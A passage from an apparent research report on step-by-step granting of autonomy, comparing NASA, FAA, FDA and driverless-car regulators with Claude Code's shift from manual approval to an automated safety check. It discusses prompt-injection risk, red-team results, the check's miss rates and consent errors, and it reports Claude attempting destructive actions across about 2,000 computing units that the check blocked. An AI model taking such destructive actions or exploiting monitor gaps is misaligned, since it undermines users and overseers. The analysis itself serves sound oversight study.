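Besides shifting standards, Vaughan blames pressure to meet schedules and budgets, and an organisation in which senior reviewers depended on project teams for their information. She found the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam struck its wing. NASA had treated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance since the design stage, so the dangerous baseline was partly there from the start.

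### Near misses that felt like successes

A flight that returns with a burned O-ring is a near miss: luck helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

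In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This is good evidence that learning isn't the whole explanation, since someone who had learned that a system was safer should have lowered that estimate.

A near miss can be a reason to trust a system less. Suppose engineers think a joint is equally likely to be sound or dangerous, with these invented probabilities for each flight:

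| Outcome | Sound joint | Dangerous joint |
|---|---|---|
| Returns undamaged | 89% | 30% |
| Returns with a burned ring | 10% | 50% |
| Lost | 1% | 20% |

If they count only the safe return, the probability that the joint is dangerous falls from 50% to 45% (80 ÷ 179). If they also count the burned ring, it rises to 83% (50 ÷ 60).

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports reduced caution among risk professionals as well as the public. Leadership may help people recognise near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was better at this when its leaders emphasised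 safety and the importance of its projects.

### "It worked last time"

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Rehberger argued that companies let agents act on untrusted material, usually without incident, and then relax human oversight because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for evidence of good security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious and well-publicised economic harm.

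An agent's record can be even more misleading than NASA's was. Engineers could recover a booster and measure the damage, but a vulnerable agent's logs look normal if nobody attacks it. If no customer has sent a malicious email, a shop owner who reads 300 good emails learns nothing about how her assistant would respond to an attack.

Rehberger's criticism applies less to companies that test their agents against attacks. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with an automated check switched on. These results are much better evidence than a month without incidents. Still, if the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such scenarios could work. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, and a real attacker could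 adapt them to the current one.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

Anthropic's documents show how Claude Code went from asking users about each command to relying mainly on an automated check, called auto mode.

| Stage | What happens before the agent acts | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | The user approves commands and file changes | Approval keeps users safe |
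| User allow-rules | Commands that match a rule run without a prompt | Many users write broad rules for convenience |
| Optional auto mode, early 2026 | An automated check replaces most prompts | People stop paying attention to prompts |
| Default on several plans from 14 August 2026 | The automated check applies unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode | It catches more dangerous commands than people do |
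| Default in most Claude apps, announced 22 October 2026 | The automated check applies to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Tests in Claude Code helped to strengthen auto mode across products |

Users' habitual approval was one of Anthropic's reasons for removing the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cited users' 93% acceptance rate when it introduced the option, and the August announcement cited 97%. Users' habituation therefore helped Claude Code gain autonomy without anyone at Anthropic having to become habituated or less careful.

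The stages increased the agent's autonomy for some users but not others. Auto mode suspends rules that let the agent run almost anything, so a user who had allowed all Python commands gets more checking than before. A user who had read every prompt, however, gets less human oversight.

The October change also depends on evidence from one kind of work. Anthropic notes that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code. Good results with coding commands are weaker evidence about apps that do other things, just as the shop owner can learn little about refunds from her good experience with emails.

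### Is the automated check safer?

Anthropic's case for its automated check is strong if the alternative is a person who has stopped reading the commands. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check also performed just as well in long sessions, when people did worse.

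Data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind of session its systems flagged. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

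Careful human reviewers may do better than the automated check. An early version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. The true miss rate for similar actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. An earlier approval can therefore make a later one more likely even when approval is automated.

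Anthropic originally wrote that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Both comparisons are fair, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But the change shows how replacing a safeguard can alter the standard for judging later proposals. Suppose the current check misses 11% of dangerous commands and a faster one misses 15%. The loss would seem small next to the current check, but it might be large compared with a careful person.

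One could argue that Anthropic should have improved the prompts. Experiments by Vance and colleagues and by Yan suggest that varied or plainly worded prompts could beat 13.6%, but not that they would reach 89%. Developers could also use an automated check for routine commands and show prompts only for a few irreversible actions, so that people might read them.

Anthropic lists three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of chips from running training jobs. Auto mode's check worked as designed, but these cases also show what Claude might do if the check failed, so they support trust in the check more than trust in the agent.

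### The dropped promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

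Anthropic openly rewrote its rule, whereas NASA officials kept theirs and repeatedly waived it, so the two cases are not closely alike. Removing a central promise is a large change that readers can easily notice. A drifting standard would more naturally produce a series of small exceptions.

Competition is a more direct explanation because it is part of the new condition. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, it may lose customers and influence without making AI development much safer. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. It may have learned since then that rivals and governments wouldn't follow its example, or it may have become less willing to accept those losses. The revised policy is consistent with both explanations.

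The change could shift the baseline, whatever caused it. An employee who joined in March 2026 has only worked under a policy that makes pausing conditional on a lead. If Anthropic weakens the policy again, that employee may compare the new policy with version 3.0 rather than with the 2023 promise. Anthropic's practice may be stricter than its policy, since it reported in August 2026 that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

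### When small releases teach

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI systems in stages, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt and introduce regulation. Developers can also find and correct mistakes while the stakes are lower. A company that kept its agents secret until they were highly autonomous would avoid accustoming the public to small increases in autonomy, but would discover many of the agents' faults when those faults could do the most harm.

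Claude Code provides some evidence for this argument. Anthropic tested its replacement for manual approval on 52 dangerous actions, drawn from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Manual approval therefore helped supply the examples for the test. But if employees see fewer approval prompts, they refuse fewer actions, so this source will provide fewer examples unless the company keeps checking some sessions by hand.

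NASA's experience shows that feedback alone isn't enough. Engineers had measurements from nearly every flight, but managers kept reconsidering what counted as acceptable after seeing the damage. When erosion reached 0.171 inches, they explained why the predicted maximum of 0.090 hadn't applied to that ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the failed prediction should also have made them doubt their analysis of the other joints. A developer learns more from a release if it decides beforehand what result would make it reverse the change. In its August announcement, Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate at which it would bring back manual approval by default.

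The trial must also be long enough to detect the errors that matter. The shop owner should keep checking refunds until errors are rarer than one in 400, given what a wrong refund costs her. She would need about 1,200 correct refunds in a row to be 95% confident of that. If she stopped after 50, the trial would mostly make automatic refunds feel normal. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because a developer could release many versions safely without learning much about how likely a catastrophe is.

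### Three explanations for the same steps

Drift, learning and commercial pressure could each have produced the sequence in Claude Code. Anthropic may have come to see less human approval as normal, or learned that its automated check worked better. It also had a business reason, since it reports that auto mode users on its Teams and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated review mode, which could mean the companies were competing or had both found a good solution.

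The published reasons point to learning, but companies naturally publish reasons that make their decisions look sound. Internal records could show whether Anthropic seriously considered better prompts, and whether it would have delayed the change after a bad test. They couldn't show what the company would have decided without the earlier stages, because there is no comparison case in which it went straight from manual approval to the October default.

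Researchers could test part of this question by giving safety reviewers at several companies the same test results and asking whether to approve the October change. A random half would see it described as an extension of the August default, and the others as a change from manual approval. If the first group approved it more often, that would show that the choice of baseline can affect experts' judgement, though it wouldn't prove that it affected Anthropic's decision.

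More case histories would be less useful if researchers kept choosing disasters. Challenger is famous because the boosters failed, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Vaughan notes that much less is known about organisations that began the same way but corrected themselves.

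## Case histories of regulators who delegated approval step by step

A regulator that held every release to a fixed standard could stop a developer's own standards from drifting. But regulators also approve things in steps, and approving one step may make them scrutinise the next one less, an effect this report calls acclimatization. Other causes could produce the same record of declining scrutiny. The agency may be short of staff, the law may tell it to judge each step against the last, companies may press it for quick approval, or it may have learned that they do good work. Few regulators have approved AI agents yet, so the longer records come from aircraft, medical devices and driverless cars.

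### Delegation at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American airliner design before airlines can fly it. According to the FAA, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 first let the agency delegate parts of this work. The people it delegates to, known as designees, check designs on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer employs them.

In *Aircraft Certification* (1993), GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification activities. GAO called the FAA's own participation questionable, although people viewed the process as safe. In 2004, GAO put the delegated share at 90%. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

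These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they don't show that the share kept growing after 1993. It had little room to grow, and a count of activities gives a minor fitting the same weight as a flight-control system. But in 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which made more companies eligible and let them perform more kinds of task. The FAA meant to hand over routine work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself.

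### How MCAS grew

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that passengers rarely experience, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the effect of MCAS grew by less than the fourfold increase in the limit.

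The new limit also gave more importance to Boeing's old assumption that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At that rate, one activation under the old limit would end after 2.2 seconds, however slowly the pilot responded. Under the new limit it could last 9.3 seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face 2.5 degrees of movement instead of the 1.1 expected with a four-second response. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about the test result, because no rule specifically required it to.

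The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the larger role of MCAS. Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because it needed corrections, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the 737 MAX that March.

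MCAS had changed by the time the FAA delegated the rest of its nearly finished analysis, and the documents that should have shown the change were out of date. Otherwise, waiting until the analysis was nearly finished before delegating the rest could have been calibrated trust. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it.

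Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the expanded range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned it, but found that MCAS never got much emphasis. The FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

### What lowered the FAA's scrutiny

NASA's managers saw each burned O-ring and accepted it, but many of the FAA's specialists never got a clear view of how MCAS had changed, so they couldn't have become used to the change. Habituation could explain why the specialists didn't ask more questions, but it isn't needed to explain why they missed the change.

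Boeing also influenced what the FAA compared MCAS with. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing did call MCAS new in some documents it gave the FAA, but the plan shows that Boeing deliberately chose a baseline that made the step look small. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, which are documents for working through unusual certification questions, and none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger.

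The law also made the previously approved design a baseline for review. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its thirteenth model. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must show that the changes and the areas they affect meet the standards, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not account for their cumulative effect. Acclimatization can't explain this part of the failure, because an engineer who had never seen a 737 would have had to follow the same rule.

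Limited staff is a strong rival explanation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The reviewers thought that shortages may have left too few specialists on the MAX. FAA managers had cited a lack of resources, industry's concerns and pressure from Congress as reasons for expanding delegation. But *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, a 2017 report by unions representing FAA employees, called their statements about resources inaccurate.

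At a congressional hearing, a Boeing vice president thanked the FAA for delegating more, and a Textron Aviation executive asked for further delegation, AVweb reported. In 2018, Congress directed the FAA to streamline certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

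The FAA also had good reasons for confidence. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, over roughly 90 million flights. The House committee argues that this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, which is the nearest thing to a claim of acclimatization in either investigation. But the committee infers this from the outcome and doesn't show that any official relaxed because of the record. The FAA's mistake was treating a safety record earned by older designs as evidence about a new function.

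Many FAA employees had not come to accept the arrangement. In a survey published in February 2020, 54% of respondents in the certification service said that the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% saw too much outside influence on the agency. The crashes may have changed their views, but the unions had already warned in 2017 about the risks of removing FAA engineers from key stages of certification. If the agency's baseline shifted, it shifted among decision-makers, despite objections from staff who did the work.

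The House report warrants some caution because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international review, which had no such party interest, supports the House report's account of fragmented information.

### Powers withdrawn and handed back

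The FAA has delegated approvals for decades, but it can evidently still refuse a step. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In 2021 it also refused to let Boeing's 777X move to the next stage of certification flight tests, saying the aircraft wasn't ready.

In 2020 Congress amended *49 U.S.C. § 44702* to bar the FAA from delegating compliance findings on a critical design feature until it has validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. For MCAS, that would have meant examining the assumed four-second pilot reaction time. The law also banned undue pressure on designees and repealed two 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to streamline certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

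The protection works only if somebody recognises the feature as critical, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest extension. According to its *Certification Reform Efforts*, the FAA later told manufacturers how to identify safety-critical information in their applications, and adopted a policy of treating as "major" any design change that appreciably affects airworthiness. This makes it harder for a company to pass off a large change as a small one.

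The FAA then restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft, saying that eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

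The alternating weeks are a better test of trust than most regulators attempt, because both sides certified the same kinds of aircraft over the same months. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and the announcement gives no numbers. A difference in how often each side missed rare defects would also be hard to detect. If each side certified 200 aircraft, and the FAA missed a serious defect in 1% of them and Boeing in 2%, the expected totals would be two and four, and chance could easily hide or reverse that difference. The trial also concerned the final check on finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing should approve its own designs, and it was design approval that went wrong with MCAS.

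### Devices judged by their ancestors

Section 510(k) of US device law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge new medical devices against a moving baseline. The FDA clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones.

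Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose the first version of an implant fails within five years in 5% of patients, and each new version fails 10% more often than the last, a change too small for laboratory tests to reveal. Ten versions later, the failure rate is 13% (5% × 1.1¹⁰), even though every reviewer could have carefully compared a new version with the one before it and found them equivalent.

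Artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket show how long a real chain can be. The FDA cleared one such hip, the ASR XL from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. A new hip could combine features from different ancestors even if nobody had tested that combination in patients. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, when British registry data showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years.

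In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the FDA's 510(k) process for clearing medical devices could not become a reliable test of safety and effectiveness while it relied on equivalence to earlier devices. Many of the original devices used for comparison were on sale before Congress set up the system in 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed them. The institute recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The institute did not claim that most cleared devices were unsafe.

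This chain can be explained without habituation, because a new reviewer would face the same legal question as a veteran. Limited staff probably helps preserve the system. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that FDA reviewers spent about 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 on a full approval. Manufacturers also have an interest in keeping the faster route.

The FDA can end a chain of 510(k) clearances. In 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, which left none legally on sale as new products. In 2019 it ordered companies to stop selling surgical mesh for transvaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse, another product that had entered the market through 510(k). But both decisions came after years of injuries, and Congress had told the agency in 1990 to decide which older high-risk devices needed full approval.

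### AI devices and changes approved in advance

More than nine in ten AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised came through the 510(k) pathway. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of such devices and found that more than a third descended directly from a device without AI. Companies must still submit performance data, so this ancestry doesn't show that the devices are unsafe. But a comparison with conventional software may leave out questions specific to AI, such as whether a program trained at one hospital works at another.

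AI software also changes after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

This gives companies more freedom, but it may limit drift. The FDA considers the planned changes together at the start instead of one by one. By law, only the version cleared before those changes can serve as a predicate, so a company can't update its software ten times under a plan and use the tenth version as the baseline for its next product. The plan's value depends on its limits, since a vague plan would let the manufacturer make almost any change without further review.

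### California's permits for driverless cars

California set out in advance the steps for approving self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

| Permission | Start | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver (DMV) | September 2014 | Company certifies earlier tests under controlled conditions; trained driver; $5 million in insurance or equivalent |
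| Testing without a driver (DMV) | Rules from April 2018; first permit that October | Company certifies that the car can drive itself in stated conditions; remote link; plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Public deployment (DMV) | Rules from April 2018; first permit in December 2020 | Summary of testing; company certifies that it is satisfied the car is safe |
| Paid rides without a driver (Commission) | Rules from November 2020; first permit in June 2022 | DMV deployment permit; passenger safety plan; regular data reports |

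Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first paid driverless permit, for late-night rides in part of San Francisco at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo across the Bay Area and Southern California. Under a 2024 state law, from July 2026 police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

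Published steps make it harder for a regulator to forget where it began, but they don't guarantee good evidence at each step. California relied heavily on companies to certify their own safety. In April 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles before an ordinary car could move to the next stage. Even if there were no crashes over that distance, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles.

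The 2023 vote is the clearest sign that the commission gave approval before it had the evidence. John Reynolds, a commissioner who had worked as a lawyer for Cruise, voted in favour while acknowledging that the commission lacked the data to compare the cars with human drivers. San Francisco's fire department had reported 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. City officials, who had no vote, opposed the expansion, and repeated exposure to the cars hadn't made them more accepting. Industry influence and optimism about the technology could explain the result just as well as acclimatization.

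Later evidence supports more confidence in Waymo. A study largely by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have. This helps to justify the 2025 expansion, but not a decision commissioners made before the data existed. The findings also don't apply to other companies. The DMV treated Waymo and Cruise separately in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits and left Waymo's in place.

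### Measuring regulators' judgements

No study seems to test whether approving one step makes regulators more lenient about the next. The FAA survey collected employees' opinions of their agency, and investigators reconstructed decisions from emails and interviews. Studies of other reviewers come closer to testing this.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, which is consistent with acclimatization. But these were private auditors, who might have grown friendly with the managers rather than used to the conditions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied US patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. Anyone who looked only at experience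 and approval rates could have mistaken the effect of having less time for acclimatization.

Researchers could run a better test with the FDA's records by comparing reviewers who had cleared a device's predicate with reviewers new to the product line, provided the agency had assigned them roughly at random and given them the same time. If the first group asked for less evidence about equally risky changes, familiarity would be a likely cause. Later recalls would help show whether those reviewers had learned what they could safely ignore or had overlooked something important.

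## Why granted autonomy is hard to take back

Granting autonomy in small steps would be less worrying if people reversed the steps as readily as they took them. Hedonic adaptation and loss aversion both suggest that the shop owner will be slower to remove a permission than she was to grant it, even though she can turn off automatic refunds with one click. She may also have come to depend on the permission, in which case her reluctance is partly sensible. Powers are sometimes taken back, as when the FAA withdrew some from Boeing for several years before returning them.

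### Getting used to a convenience

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a pleasure or pain as people get used to its cause. In the best-known study, from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had won nothing and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the non-winners in ordinary things such as breakfast or a chat with a friend. The paralysed people averaged 2.96, so even this study doesn't show complete adaptation. The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents.

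In a 1999 review, Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein distinguish two processes that could make a pleasure fade. A person's adaptation level may shift, so that she stops noticing a constant condition but still notices changes, as someone used to a warm room notices the temperature only when a window opens. Or she may become desensitized and react less to changes too. Only a shifted adaptation level should cause trouble when the owner takes autonomy back. If automatic refunds save her an hour a day, she enjoys the hour at first and then treats it as normal. Turning them off then feels like losing an hour, even though it only returns her to where she began.

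Later research found that adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed the same people for years and found that, on average, their life satisfaction didn't fully recover from unemployment or severe disability. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) also found that winners of large Swedish lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. The owner may therefore go on enjoying her free hour, and if she does, her refusal to give it up isn't a bias.

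Adaptation should also work in reverse. If she went back to issuing refunds by hand, the work should bother her most in the first weeks and less after that. A one-week trial without automatic refunds would therefore make giving them up for good seem worse than it would be.

### A worked example

The loss aversion coefficient is the number by which people multiply a loss when they weigh it against a gain. Someone with a coefficient of 2 will take a 50/50 bet that could cost her $100 only if she could win more than $200.

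Suppose automatic refunds are worth 10 units a month to the owner and her loss-aversion coefficient is 2, so losses count double. If she hasn't allowed them yet, their benefit is a gain of 10 and the expected harm from wrong refunds is a loss, so she allows them only if the harm is below 5. If she already has them, turning them off is a loss of 10, which counts as 20, and avoiding the harm is a gain, so she turns them off only if the harm exceeds 20. Between 5 and 20, she keeps her current setting. Without loss aversion, she would switch at 10 in either direction.

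So loss aversion discourages granting autonomy as well as removing it, and by itself it causes no drift. It causes drift when something else gets her past the first threshold, such as a free month with the feature switched on. Changes in her estimate of the harm could also get her past it. If her monthly estimate swings between 4 and 15, she will allow refunds when it is low and keep allowing them when it is high.

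The threshold of 20 also depends on the owner seeing the avoided harm as a gain, which means she has come to treat a certain number of wrong refunds as normal. If each wrong refund still feels like a loss, the harm counts double too, and she turns the feature off at 10, just as she would without loss aversion. She is therefore too reluctant to turn it off only if she has come to treat both the errors and the convenience as normal.

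### How large the coefficient is

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. It reports that 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts replicated, though some effects were smaller. This strongly supports the theory as a whole, but the study did not measure a loss aversion coefficient. It tested six other departures from standard economic theory, such as people's tendency to overweight small probabilities.

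The largest source for the loss aversion coefficient is Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), which pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. It found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower estimates from two smaller reviews. One covered 17 studies of gambles and found 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of brand choice and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Tversky and Kahneman's own 1992 estimate was 2.25.

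These differences matter more than they seem to, because the upper threshold equals the lower one multiplied by the square of the coefficient.

| Coefficient | Source | Allows refunds if harm is below | Turns them off if harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | 10 | 10 |
| 1.31 | Review of 17 gamble studies | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | 4.4 | 22.5 |

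Loss aversion also varies between people, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real payoffs, covering a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier samples, mostly students in laboratories, had suggested that 70% to 90% of people are loss averse. A loss-tolerant owner with a coefficient of 0.8 would allow refunds whenever the harm was below 12.5 and turn them off whenever it was above 8, so having already allowed them wouldn't make her more likely to keep them. If half of all owners are like her, loss aversion can't be a general reason why autonomy is hard to take back.

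Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence to the contrary. Gal writes in Scientific American (*Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*) that price rises don't affect what people buy any more than price cuts do, and that messages about losses are no more persuasive than messages about gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, call this conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. According to a summary on the blog beoutlines (2019), they concede that loss aversion is less universal than most people think, but point out that many people refuse risky bets with highly favourable odds. It seems reasonable to treat loss aversion as real but dependent on the person and the situation.

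Gal and Rucker propose inertia as an alternative to loss aversion. People with no strong preference leave things as they are, without feeling losses more keenly than gains. Inertia would keep automatic refunds switched on just as effectively as loss aversion. But if the vendor made every owner choose "on" or "off" each month, with neither preselected, inertia should largely disappear, while loss aversion should persist.

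The endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, is similarly hard to interpret. In a classic experiment summarised in The Behavioral Scientist's *Endowment Effect*, the typical owner of a mug wanted $5.25 for it, while the typical buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, replicated the effect among 4,000 US adults using lotteries, but found little evidence that the people who showed it were the loss-averse ones. An owner who demands a lot to give up automatic refunds may have a reason other than loss aversion.

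### Two models taken away

AI companies have twice taken popular models away from users at short notice, which gives some idea of how people react outside the laboratory. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which people had been using in ChatGPT for more than a year. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users complaining of broken workflows. OpenAI soon gave in and brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, while Gizmodo, quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*, wrote of a 72-hour revolt.

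*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% mentioned practical dependence, such as work processes built around the model, and 27% mentioned emotional attachment. Since 6.3% mentioned both, about two thirds mentioned neither. Some users objected mainly to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers about 57,000 classifiable posts, also found complaints about short notice and about replacements that weren't ready.

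The posts can't show how common these feelings were, because people who didn't mind had no reason to post. They also mix loss aversion with ordinary preference. One commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) thought the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Someone who believes that would prefer GPT-4o even without having used either model.

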